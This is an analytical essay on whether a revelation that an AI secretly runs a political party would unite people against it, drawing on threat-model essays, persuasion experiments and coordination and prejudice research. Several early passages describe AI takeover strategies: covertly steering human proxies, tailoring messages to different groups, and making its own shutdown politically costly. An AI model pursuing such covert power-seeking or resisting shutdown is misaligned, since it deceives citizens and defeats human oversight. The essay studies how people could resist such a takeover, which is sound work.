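# Would People Unite Against an AI Found to Be Behind a Political Movement?

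## What is the dispute about?

In a hypothetical AI takeover, an AI system gains lasting control over a country, or over humanity, that people never meant to give it. Researchers who worry about this usually have in mind a *misaligned AI*, one that pursues aims its developers and the public did not intend and would not endorse. Much of the writing on the subject describes hacking or new weapons. A smaller part describes the *persuasion route*, in which the AI gains political power mainly by convincing, recruiting and advising people. The obvious weakness of this route is that it depends on people, who can change their minds when they learn they have been helping an AI. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether they would.

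In an invented case, a new reform party in a mid-sized democracy promises cheaper housing and honest courts. Its candidates are likeable and its messages are persuasive, and it wins a parliamentary majority in a clean election. It stays popular in office, where it replaces the heads of the electoral commission and the public broadcaster, each time by a lawful vote. After eighteen months, someone leaks the party's internal records, which show that an AI chose its strategy, wrote its messages and selected its leaders. The prime minister and all the other ministers are human. Some of them knew their instructions came from an AI, while others thought they came from a consultancy. The records do not show the AI's ultimate goal.

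The ministers are *human proxies*, people or organisations that act for the AI in public, knowingly or not. The leak is the *revelation*, the moment when it becomes public that an AI directs a movement or institution. Optimists expect *coordinated resistance* to follow, in which groups act against a power-seeker because each expects the others to act too.

### How an AI could get that far

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay from an online forum on AI risk, explains why an AI might build a political movement. Its imagined AI understands people and history very well, but it runs in one large datacentre and cannot copy itself elsewhere without losing much of its ability. If it started on a drone factory or a biology laboratory, somebody would notice and switch it off. If it won over only the few employees who look after it, legislators or another state could still step in. So it tries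 to make its own shutdown "very undesirable to as large a group of human beings as possible". It builds a movement and pitches the same material differently to different groups. The keenest followers get something like a religion, the middle gets economic renewal, and the powerful get a hint that the AI will win anyway and they had better join. Each new block of supporters makes the movement politically harder to attack.

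The essay calls all this "very uncertain". The scenario requires a long period in which AIs can lead a mass movement but cannot yet seize infrastructure outright, and it assumes one AI is well ahead of the rest. It also assumes that 25 to 30 percent of the public will readily adopt a fanatical new creed, but the essay gives no data for this figure.

Once its proxies hold office, the AI can use a method that human leaders have already worked out. In *gradual aggrandizement*, leaders expand their power step by step while keeping the forms of law and elections. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) describes how elected executives weaken the checks on their power one at a time, through referendums, legislatures and friendly courts, so that they can present each change as the voters' will. Turkey is one of its main examples. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and then raised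 its share of the vote twice. A 2004 revision of the penal code exposed journalists to prosecution. A 2010 referendum let the president name fourteen of the seventeen constitutional court judges. In 2014 the justice minister gained power over the body that appoints and disciplines judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

Power grabs of this kind meet weaker resistance than coups because no single step prompts everyone to act. In a coup, tanks appear or a president suspends the constitution, and everyone sees it on the same morning and knows that the others see it too. A new defamation law alarms journalists but looks routine to people who dislike journalists. Anyone who protests against it risks doing so alone, and will have less credibility when the next law comes. Bermeo notes that defending democracy is especially hard when the situation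 is "fluid and ill-defined". Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, who drew on sixteen cases for *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021), count the incremental pace of abuses among their three main mechanisms because it divides and disorients the opposition. Somer and McCoy (2026) observe in *Alarm or Caution?* that even people who agree that democracy needs defending often disagree about how urgent the danger is and what to do about it.

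Bermeo judged the present forms of democratic backsliding easier to reverse than those of the Cold War, which is a drawback for anyone trying to erode a democracy slowly.

### The two positions

Optimists argue that a takeover by a misaligned AI would be bad for nearly everyone, whatever their party or income, so nearly everyone would have a reason to fight it once they recognized it and saw that others would fight too. In a civil war, by contrast, some groups stand to gain, so people have reasons to take different sides.

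Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled seizures of power at the research group Forethought, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that "it's easy to unite everyone behind the vision" of humanity staying in control of AI, whereas warnings about power grabs by humans can turn into finger-pointing at individuals. He also thinks that gaining power gradually suits an AI less well than it suits a politician. A human can become president and then dismantle the checks on the presidency, but an AI cannot legally be president, so gradual gains could only be a step towards a later seizure of power.

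Davidson was talking about a goal people could agree on in advance. He did not predict what a country would do about a government it had already elected, which is a harder test. The legal barrier also matters little in the case of the reform party, because a human holds every office.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* states the other position most bluntly. The essay is built around an argument between its author and a friend, who held that power is something like an efficient market because people adapt to new tricks and "society resists, pushes back". The author replied that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte had managed to take control of countries, so a superintelligent AI could too. In the author's view, it would only have to back the rise of one ambitious person, or better, "a portfolio of human proxies".

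The author uses the word "portfolio" to answer the objection that the famous dictators may have been mostly lucky, and that nobody can plan to be Lenin. The author grants that most people with such ambitions fail, but argues that an AI could back many of them at once and give more support to those who make progress. It could also wait for a crisis or help to cause one. The author thinks the heads of AI companies would be the first and most obvious targets. The author claims only that this approach would work, and does not expect a takeover to happen this way, since a superintelligence would probably have faster means.

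This is a strong argument that ambitious outsiders can capture states, but it doesn't establish how followers would react to a revelation. Lenin's followers knew whom they were following and never discovered that he was a front for something that was not human, so his career is little evidence of what they would have done. The essay also overlooks a risk of a large portfolio, since every additional proxy who knows the truth is one more person who might leak it.

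The two sides disagree about whether people would recognise an AI takeover if a popular person fronted it, some voters liked its policies, and perhaps a few supporters knew about the AI and backed it anyway. Neither side expects people to welcome an AI that openly announces it is taking over.

### How persuasive is AI now?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes it much harder to argue that no AI persuades well enough for any of this to matter. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans before collecting the data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about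 something non-political.

Relative to that control, the AIs moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 6.9 for professional canvassers. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics, had spent about eight paid hours on research and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. This raised their effect to 9.7 points, still about 4 points below that of the AIs.

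Most of the AIs' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AIs to human length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

The fourth experiment measured donations rather than opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

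Five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable), and the effect on donations had disappeared. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a £1 donation is very different from a vote. A party can talk to the same voters every week, which might offset the fading, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question for future work.

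Nobody told the participants in the experiments whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the results show little about whether people stay persuaded after learning it was a machine. The experiments also tested only conversation, and not the separate skills of choosing a strategy and picking leaders, which did at least as much for the reform party.

### What exactly would the leak reveal?

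Leaked records like the party's could expose four things at once, and voters might be angry about any of them:

- a non-human actor: an AI was making the decisions
- deception: the party hid this from the people who voted for it
- hostile aims: the AI wanted something that voters would never have endorsed
- bad results: the government did harm

These can occur separately. If a secretive billionaire had run the party by the same methods, people would still have been deceived, even with no AI involved. If the party had announced on its first day that an AI planned its campaigns, there would have been no deception. An honest AI with decent aims could still wreck the housing market, and an AI with terrible aims might govern very well for years to keep its supporters.

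The question is whether the first item, the fact that the actor is not human, would by itself unite people who otherwise would not cooperate. Real scandals rarely provide an answer because they combine all four items. A voter who leaves the reform party after the leak may simply hate being lied to, in which case they would have left over the billionaire too.

The separation also exposes a gap in the optimists' argument. They say that people will unite because a takeover is bad for nearly everyone, which is a claim about aims and results. The leak proves only that an AI was in charge. The public would still have to conclude that the AI endangers everyone. People might do so unaided, by assuming that an AI in hiding means harm, and in that case being non-human matters a great deal. Otherwise, the leak starts an argument about the AI's aims, and the party's supporters and opponents will probably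 divide over it much as they did over everything else.

### What the optimists need

For the optimists to be right about the reform party, five things have to happen:

1. **People find out.** The records have to leak and then reach voters who do not follow politics closely. Proxies who do not know whom they serve cannot give the AI away.
2. **They believe it.** The party will say that the records are forgeries.
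3. **They blame the AI.** This takes *attribution*: establishing who or what is responsible for an action, to a standard that others accept. Ministers can say that the AI was a tool, like a polling firm. Their opponents may prefer to blame the ministers, or the company that built the system.
4. **They see a threat to everyone.** A family that has just got a cheaper flat may see an attack on its own side.
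5. **They act together while they still can.**

If each of the five conditions had a four-in-five chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all five would hold about one time in three. Those numbers are made up, but they show why someone can find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion. But the optimists need only enough people to unite, including some whose cooperation the government cannot do without.

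The last condition depends partly on timing. *Countering Illiberalism in Liberal Democracies* (Capoccia, 2026), which is about human opponents of liberal democracy, finds a "temporal paradox" in fighting them. Early on they are easier to beat, but the public is unsure that they are a threat, so it is hard to get people to act together. Later the threat is plain, but fewer countermeasures are left. Information from outside helps if it arrives before the illiberals' own conduct reveals them as a threat. It must also be information that their opponents can use in public, not just private suspicions among a few politicians.

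A leak could be information of that kind. In the reform party's case, the leak comes after the changes at the electoral commission and the broadcaster, so what it can achieve depends on how far those changes have gone, as well as on what people do with it. According to *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, irregular attempts to remove an elected leader contribute to democratic breakdown, while more moderate opposition gains time until the next election. That is a good reason for patience with a human government, but patience is less safe against an AI, which may be using the same time to reach a position from which no election can remove it.

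## How would a revelation turn private doubts into joint resistance?

Well before the leak, many people in the reform party's country may privately doubt their government. Such doubts can stay hidden for a long time, because people are often badly wrong about what others think. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) cites a 1972 survey in which 15 percent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72 percent believed that most white people in their area did.

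Chwe, a political scientist, treats rebellion as a *coordination problem*, in which each person wants to join only if enough others do. Police can arrest a dozen protesters but not a hundred thousand, so someone who would march in a crowd has good reason not to march alone. The marchers' motives can differ, as long as nobody becomes less willing to come as the turnout grows. Militants will come if a few others do, moderates want a respectable turnout, and some people just like big crowds.

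A *free-rider problem* is harder to solve than a coordination problem. Each person would rather stay home and let others take the risk, however many turn out, and it takes rewards or punishments to change that. Optimists about a revelation implicitly assume a coordination problem. News can show people that others share their doubts, but it can't stop them from wanting others to take the risk. Real protest movements probably have some of both problems.

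### Private news and public news

Chwe uses a story about a bus to explain what people need to know about each other. Two colleagues are riding home, separated by the crowd, when a friend on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other goes. Both hear the shout, but neither knows that the other heard it, so both stay on the bus.

They lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The colleagues could achieve this by catching each other's eye as the friend shouts, even though such an endless series sounds impossible.

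Egyptian bread prices are a political example. The price of a loaf stayed the same for nearly thirty years, and when President Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, major riots followed. Later the government gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaves had shrunk, but they could not tell how many others had noticed. Gradual aggrandizement resembles the shrinking loaves, while a revelation would be more like the open price rise.

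How the news travels also matters. During the 1996 Republican primary, callers for Bob Dole's campaign phoned more than ten thousand Iowa voters and attacked a rival's tax plan while posing as "Iowa Farm Families". A spokesperson defended the calls by saying they mirrored the campaign's television commercials. Chwe replies that a television viewer knows other people are watching, whereas someone who gets a phone call has little idea who else got one. In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, he also describes a soap opera that seemed to affect its audience only when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings.

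If the leaked records reached each voter in a private message, everyone could know about the AI and still do nothing. An AI that talks to voters individually could also give each of them a different explanation of the leak, and none of them would know what their neighbours had heard.

### Two groups and one government

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the policing of rulers as a coordination problem among citizens, which is hard for them to solve without some central direction because they are in different positions. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast, 2005) starts from a society with one sovereign and two citizens.

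A model of that size is enough for the reform party. Suppose that the trade unions and the employers' federation could force the government out together, but that neither could do it alone. Each group gets one of three payoffs, in arbitrary units:

- *s* if both groups resist and succeed
- *f* if it resists alone and fails
- *a* if it acquiesces

Let *p* be the chance, as the unions see it, that the employers will join them. Resisting is then worth *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* on average. The unions should resist if this is more than *a*, which means that

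*p* > (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The right-hand side is the group's *resistance threshold*, the lowest chance of others joining at which resisting is worth it. With *s* = 8 and *f* = 1, the threshold depends on how well the group lives under the government:

| Payoff from acquiescing (*a*) | Resistance threshold |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/7, or 14% |
| 4 | 3/7, or 43% |
| 6 | 5/7, or 71% |
| 9 | none: the group never resists |

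A government can move a group down this table by granting it favours. A tax cut for employers might raise their *a* from 4 to 6, and they would then need to be much surer that the unions would join them before risking a revolt. At *a* = 9, employers are better off under the government than after a successful revolt, so they would not revolt even if they were certain the unions would join them.

The government also needs to buy off only one of the two groups. If the employers are at 9, the unions can work out that the employers will never join. The unions' threshold may still be 43 percent, but their *p* is zero, so they stay home too, however angry they are.

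Weingast applies his framework to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. James II had relied on the Tories against their rivals, the Whigs, but then turned on the Tories too, and the two parties joined to remove him. In the model's terms, he let the favoured group's *a* fall. A well-advised government would try to avoid that mistake, and the reform party has a very capable AI advising it.

The model also shows why private news is not enough. Suppose that the unions and the employers each see the leaked records in secret, and that *a* falls from 6 to 4 for both. Each group now needs only a 43 percent chance that the other will join. But each thinks the other hasn't seen the records and still needs 71 percent, so neither moves. If the records are on the evening news instead, each group knows that the other's threshold has fallen too, so *p* rises.

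Optimists argue that a revelation changes both numbers. It lowers *a*, because the same tax cut looks worse when it comes from an AI with unknown aims, and it raises *p*, because everybody gets the news at once. If *a* fell to 2, even a group that expected to resist alone six times out of seven would be on the verge of resisting.

Pessimists reply that the human proxies keep *p* low and the benefits keep *a* high. The ministers are familiar people who deny everything, and the unions may believe the records but still doubt that the employers do. The leak also doesn't reduce the tax cut.

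So the two sides can agree that a leak would alarm people and still disagree about whether those people would resist. If the leak doubled *p* from 30 to 60 percent, groups with *a* = 4 would resist and groups with *a* = 6 would not.

Neither side says much about *f*, although it affects the threshold a good deal. If courts or foreign friends protected people who resisted alone, so that *f* rose from 1 to 3, the threshold at *a* = 4 would fall from 43 to 20 percent. A government that controls the courts can lower *f*.

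### Buying off one group in the laboratory

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, tested a version of Weingast's game on real people. One player, the leader, can take 6 units from one of the other two players, the victim. Of these, 3 are destroyed, the leader keeps 2, and the remaining player, the beneficiary, gets 1. Resisting costs something whether or not it works, and it works only if the victim and the beneficiary both resist. A purely selfish beneficiary who plays once will never resist, so the victim has no reason to resist either.

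Some people will give up money to stop treatment they think is unfair, and Weingast had argued that repeated play helps citizens cooperate. Cason and Mui found that it helped less than hoped, as leaders also used it to target beneficiaries who had resisted in earlier rounds. Even when the same three people played together repeatedly, leaders chose to divide and conquer at least half the time. When the researchers reshuffled the players' labels every round, so that the leader could not tell who had rebelled, beneficiaries became significantly more likely to resist. This is discouraging for anyone facing an AI that is good at surveillance, because it could identify those who resist.

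Letting the two players privately signal to each other whether they meant to resist worked better, and the beneficiary's signal was critical. A later experiment, *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), found that free-form messages raised the rate of successful joint resistance to 58 percent, from 15 percent with more restricted communication. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015), every player was a group that had to decide together, and groups resisted at the same rate as individuals. This gives some support for treating unions and employers as single players.

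These results suggest that the reform party should watch the groups that have benefited from the government. If the unions were ready to act anyway, a leak that makes them angrier changes little, but a statement from the employers that they are ready to act too could change a lot. However, the players in the experiments knew exactly what each outcome would pay, while the unions and the employers would still be arguing about the AI's goals.

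### Is "an AI is in charge" a good signal?

Even with common knowledge, the two groups can get stuck acquiescing. If *a* is 4 for both, each gets 8 if both resist and 4 if both acquiesce, but in either case neither gains by switching alone. They need a signal to switch at the same time.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) studied how people coordinate when they can't talk. In one of his experiments, people had to choose a meeting place on a map with a single house and many crossroads. Eleven chose the house and so met, while the other four each chose a different crossroads. The house was a *focal point*, a conspicuous place, event or line that lets people coordinate because each expects the others to treat it as the signal. It helps a great deal if a focal point is the only one of its kind.

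Schelling thought that apparently spontaneous revolts might depend on a shared signal. When a government can easily get rid of leaders, people need a signal so plain that "everyone can be sure that everyone else reads the same signal", and an "incident" can provide it in place of a leader. The signal could even come from an outsider with no other claim to lead, so it might not matter much for coordination whether the reform party's records came from a foreign spy agency or a disgruntled contractor.

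He also argued that people's expectations tend not to settle on differences of degree. Neither side used poison gas on the battlefields of the Second World War, and the agreement was largely unspoken. Both sides could recognise "no gas" as a rule without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and in what circumstances.

By this standard, "the courts have been weakened" is a poor signal. Courts weaken by degrees, and nobody can say which appointment made them too weak. The opposition also says it about most governments it dislikes, so supporters have learned to ignore it. "An AI is in charge" sounds like a yes-or-no fact. It isn't one of any party's usual complaints, and it puts every voter on the same side. It also becomes public on a particular day, as a coup does.

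This is probably the best argument the optimists have, and it has two weaknesses.

AI involvement in politics comes in degrees. The reform party's AI chose the strategy and the leaders. Another party's AI might test slogans, and a third party might use one only to correct spelling. "No AI in politics" would be as clear a rule as "no gas" in war, but a country whose ministries use AI every day has already given it up. The remaining rule would be something like "not this much AI", and people would have to agree on how much is too much. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that when ordinary people have to punish violations themselves, they need a shared scheme for judging what deserves punishment. No such scheme exists yet for AI in government.

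The ministers could exploit this without refuting anything. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people with different incomes had to share a tax bill without talking, and most of them split it in proportion to income. When he cluttered the puzzle with details about family size and spending habits, most people fell back on an equal split, because the details had drowned out the income signal. A government could similarly flood the news with details about which model the party used, who approved its advice and what software the opposition had bought. (Whether people would believe the records at all is a separate problem.)

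The other weakness is that knowing the fact doesn't settle what people should do next. They could strike, go to court, demand new elections, try to get the AI switched off, or wait and vote the party out. If the unions call a strike while the employers file a lawsuit, each may end up resisting without the other's support.

Schelling's work suggests a partial remedy. He imagines two parachutists, one of whom idly remarks before the plane fails that if he had to meet somebody down there, he would head for the highest hill. The other may think this a stupid idea, but once they have jumped, both will go to the hill. A law passed in calmer times could coordinate people in the same way. It could define what counts as an AI directing a party and require an election within, say, sixty days of a court finding that one had. Even people who disliked the law's details would know what everyone else expected.

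### What if there are many groups?

Real opposition movements consist of many groups, and *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a conflict over jobs in which the number of groups can vary. A "pro-human movement", made up of people whose work AI is already replacing and people whose work it will replace later, opposes the companies and others who want to deploy AI without restrictions.

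The human side has *m* parts and the AI side has *n*. They fight along a line of battlefields, and after each battle the front moves one place towards the loser's end. A side loses the war when the front has passed through all its parts. A side with more parts can therefore lose more battles before it loses the war, but each part is smaller and wins less often.

In the simplest version, the odds in a battle depend only on the relative size of the two parts that meet. If the AI side's total strength is *k* times that of the human side, the human side's chance of winning the war is

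*q* = [1 − (*km*/*n*)^*m*] / [1 − (*km*/*n*)^(*m*+*n*)],

except when *km* = *n*, where it is simply *m*/(*m* + *n*).

If the AI side has ten parts and four times the human side's strength, a fully united human side wins 60 percent of the time. A human side split in two wins 39 percent of the time, and one split in five wins about once in a thousand. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best whenever the opponent is strong enough. Against a weak opponent, it can be slightly worse. If the AI side had only half the human side's strength, one united movement would win 95 percent of the time and two separate ones 99 percent.

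Unity has a price. Each member pays a cost *c* up front, whether or not its side goes on to win. Victory brings a benefit *b* in every later period, which members discount at a rate *r*, and any single member can veto the merger. A member agrees to unite only if

[*b* / (e^*r* − 1)] × (the increase in *q*) > *c*.

In the example, merging two parts into one raises *q* by about 21 percentage points. A member who values victory at 10 units should therefore be willing to give up as much as about 2 units for the merger.

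Park and Tegmark derive five reasons why a member might refuse to unite. *Myopic* members care little about the future. *Naive* ones underestimate the harm the other side would do them. *Collaborationists* expect to gain from the other side's victory, so they would refuse even if uniting required no sacrifice. *Defeatists* think the other side is so strong that unity is pointless, and *complacent* members think it is so weak that unity is unnecessary. All five can apply even to people who are sure that others would join them, so solving the coordination problem doesn't guarantee that members will unite.

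The model leaves out much of what makes the reform party's case difficult. Everyone in it already knows who the opponent is, and the opponent has no human proxies. The veto is also unrealistic, since a country can remove a government while plenty of people stay at home. Dropping the veto would stop a few collaborationists from blocking everyone else, but it would also let members benefit from unity without taking part, so some would leave the resistance to others.

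The evidence from history is thin. Park and Tegmark describe Napoleon's Italian campaign of 1796–97, in which 38,000 French troops beat 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians by separating them. They also describe Keep America Beautiful, an anti-littering group that the packaging industry created. In their account, it divided environmentalists who wanted to pick up litter from those who wanted less packaging. Park and Tegmark chose these examples to illustrate the model, do not count the cases that contradict it, and call the support "preliminary".

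Their list does suggest one way a revelation could backfire. News that an AI is in charge should make people less naive and less complacent, but it could also make them defeatist. After learning that the AI has run a country for eighteen months without the public noticing, people may conclude that it will be ready for whatever they try. In the two-group model, joint resistance always succeeds. If people thought it would succeed only half the time, and would otherwise leave them as badly off as resisting alone, the threshold at *a* = 4 would rise from 43 to 86 percent.

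## Does a non-human rival make human groups feel closer?

The unions and the employers in the two-group model care only about their own payoffs, but real groups might also care about each other's. If the leak made the employers feel they were on the same side as the unions, they might resist for the unions' sake, even though their own tax cut was worth as much as before. Some psychologists think a non-human rival can bring human groups together like this.

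The idea comes from the *common ingroup identity model*. People favour members of their own group over outsiders, but who counts as an outsider depends on which group they have in mind. Fans of rival football clubs, for example, see each other as part of the same group when the national team plays. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026), a study of help for immigrants, explains that when people come to see two groups as parts of one larger group, they extend their favouritism to the former outsiders.

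The largest such group is humanity. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) proposed in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* that robots bring this group to mind, because the differences between Christians and Muslims look small next to the difference between either and a machine. They use *panhumanism* to mean a sense of belonging with all other humans, whatever their race, religion or country.

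### The robot studies

Jackson and colleagues ran six studies and reported 3,312 participants, although the final samples add up to 3,022. Most of the studies measured attitudes toward four outgroups: immigrants and people of another race, religion or sexual orientation.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Nothing (a survey) | People more anxious about robots were less prejudiced (correlations of −0.16 to −0.25) |
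| 2 | 323 | A news article: robots are taking jobs, or robots are a fad | Less prejudice after the first article (*d* about 0.2) |
| 3 | 599 | Whether people also rated a humanoid robot | Ratings of outgroups rose by 7.7 points on a 100-point scale |
| 4 | 729 | Whether an imagined community included robots | The bonus gap between White and Black workers fell from $4.67 to $1.29 |
| 5 | 583 | An essay about robots, an anxious moment or breakfast | More panhumanism, but no overall change in prejudice |
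| 6 | 607 | A prompt about robots, or one about human leaders and doctors | More panhumanism, and ratings of outgroups rose by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale |

The survey in Study 1 can't show that robots changed anyone's views. Before running their regressions, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from their individual answers. That step alone can create a negative link, because someone whose worry about robots is above their own average has to be below it on something else.

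In Study 2, *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. At *d* = 0.22, a random reader of the first article would be less prejudiced than a random reader of the second about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The difference was barely statistically significant on two of the three measures and not significant on the third. The control condition was also weak, because the second article told people that their jobs were safe. Robots may have made one group more tolerant, or the second article may have made its readers less tolerant.

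Study 3 dealt with that problem by adding a robot to the list of candidates. Participants said how they would feel about members of each outgroup as a boss, politician, doctor, military commander or spouse for their child. But people who are also considering a robot for these roles may rate every human more generously without feeling closer to any of them.

Study 4 came closest to measuring behaviour. Each participant played the treasurer of a future community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among 30 people, whose photographs and job titles they saw. An equal split would have given everyone $100. When the community was all human, Black workers got $4.67 less than White workers on average. When it included robots, the gap was $1.29 and no longer differed significantly from zero. The gap for Asian workers also shrank, from $2.58 to $1.18, but that change was not significant. The money was imaginary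 and belonged to the community, so participants gave up no money of their own by treating people equally.

The last two studies tested whether panhumanism was the reason for the change. In Study 5, participants sorted twelve groups, such as Muslims, Catholics and left-wing extremists, into the same box as themselves or a different one. Those who had written about robots put one more group in their own box, on average, than other participants did, and people who put more groups in their own box were less prejudiced. Yet the robot essay did not reduce prejudice overall. Jackson and colleagues suspect that they were unlucky in their sampling, or that the sorting task was so absorbing that it wiped out the essay's effect.

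In Study 6, people chose how far a circle marked "You" should overlap one marked "Humanity". The overall effect returned with this simpler measure, and Jackson and colleagues conclude that panhumanism fully explains it. But multiplying the coefficients in their model attributes only about 2 of the 5 points to panhumanism. They also measured panhumanism without varying it separately, so people who are tolerant for other reasons may simply feel closer to humanity. The robot prompt was also somewhat leading, because it asked participants to consider how they might feel about other humans.

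The researchers pooled their results and found an average effect of *d* = 0.26, with similar effects across income and political groups. The similarity across political groups supports the optimists, whose case depends on people in different parties responding. The effect is probably real in the conditions they tested, but it is small, and the studies do little to show how long it lasts.

### When automation divides people instead

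*Realistic group conflict theory* predicts the opposite. It holds that groups become hostile when they compete for scarce things such as jobs and housing. Robots that take jobs leave fewer for people, so native workers should resent immigrants more.

A larger body of evidence supports this. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports twelve studies with 31,581 people. In American and European data from 1986 to 2017, people who worried more about automation also had more negative attitudes to immigrants. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* adds that the link remained after the researchers adjusted for political ideology and other worries about employment. In Gamez-Djokic and Waytz's final experiment, participants decided what share of each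 group of workers a company should lay off. They laid off a larger share of the immigrants when the company was automating than when it was restructuring.

The closest thing to a replication of the robot studies also went against what the optimists expect. Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*, showed 400 people news pages based on those of Jackson and colleagues. The more threatening page made people less inclined to help outgroups, but not less inclined to help their own group. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because helping is a different outcome from prejudice, but helping is closer to what the employers would have to do for the unions.

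*AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* (Wang and Peng, 2023) gives the optimists some support. In samples of 806, 886 and 981 people, mostly or entirely Chinese, those with more hands-on experience of AI identified more strongly with humanity relative to their own nation. The link held after the researchers controlled for education and experience of living or travelling abroad. But it is a correlation, and outward-looking people may be keener to try new technology.

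Jackson and colleagues knew about the opposing evidence and added their own finding that, across 37 countries, prejudice had grown more in those that had automated fastest. They suggest two conditions for a better outcome. People have to see robots as a distinct group, like humanoid factory workers, and not just as an economic change, like self-checkout tills. People also have to know that robots are causing their troubles, or they may blame foreigners.

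The second condition often fails. *Misattributed blame* (2021) found, using a 2016 national survey of Americans, that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade and favour limits on immigration. *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks* (Buzzelli, 2023) found that people who lose out from automation in six rich countries also wrongly blame migrants.

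Xu and colleagues explain the difference in another way. In an earlier version of their paper, *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies* (2024), they argue that a shared threat unites people who think that it affects everyone equally and that there are enough resources to deal with it. If resources look scarce or some people suffer much more than others, they argue, people look for scapegoats. This suggests that unity is less likely in the reform party's country, where the government has deliberately given some groups more than others. Employers got a tax cut and unions did not, so they have experienced the AI differently.

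Threats can also divide people or make them favor hierarchy. *When Fear Breeds Division* (2025) found that perceived threats, including nuclear contamination, worsened people's attitudes to those who held opposing opinions. *Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy*, by Xu, Yu and others, reports three experiments with 1,128 participants in China. According to Dolan's account of them in *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (2026), people who read that robots were replacing workers felt less in control of their lives, which was associated with a stronger preference for strict social rankings. In the third experiment, the robot threat had no such effect on people who had read that society had sound laws for dealing with AI. The discovery that an AI was behind a political movement would suggest that such laws had failed, so it might make some voters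 want a strong leader, possibly the one they already have.

### Would people accept a humanlike machine as one of "us"?

A common human identity is useful against an AI only if people keep treating machines as outsiders. AI systems can already pass for human in conversation, and people might come to accept them as equals.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues tested this in six experiments in *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (2025), mostly by showing participants a photograph of a real person. They told some participants that it showed a human and others that it showed an advanced robot. In one experiment, all participants saw the same photograph of a woman who supposedly worked in a pharmacy. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated how comfortable they would feel shopping there at 9.1 when told she was human and 5.4 when told she was a robot. Their ratings of whether she had consciousness and a soul were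 8.6 and 1.7, respectively.

De Freitas and colleagues call this tendency *anti-robot speciesism* and offer two explanations for it, one of which is biology. In another experiment, they described the robots as indistinguishable from humans in every way, but participants still denied that the robots had consciousness and empathy. This denial was statistically associated with the belief that the robots were not living organisms.

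The other explanation is convenience, as people seem to deny a machine a mind more readily when they would otherwise feel bad about using it. Some participants learned that humanlike robots worked in radioactive mines until the radiation destroyed them. These participants rated the robots' capacity to understand harm at 40 out of 100, compared with 47 among participants who had not heard about the mines. Their moral concern for the robots was also lower, at 35 compared with 51.

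In the fifth experiment, with 610 people, some participants rated a shop employee they believed to be human, then learned that it was a robot and rated it again. The average rating was 6.4 for the human, 5.7 for a robot identified as one from the start, and 5.5 for the hidden robot. People rated the employee lower for being a robot, and hiding that fact made no significant further difference on average.

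This is some of the most direct evidence that being non-human matters even without deception. But the effect varied with people's views. Participants had answered questions about the moral standing of robots two days earlier, and the 35 percent with the least speciesist views rated the openly declared robot about as highly as the human. The hidden robot seems to have received low ratings regardless of people's views, and De Freitas and colleagues suspect this is because participants felt deceived. If so, about a third of people would object only to the deception.

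The experiments were about shop staff and did not test whether people who dislike robots feel warmer towards other humans. Anti-robot speciesism could even help the reform party's ministers, because a voter who is sure that machines can't want anything may find it easy to believe that the AI was only a tool.

### From warmer feelings to joint resistance

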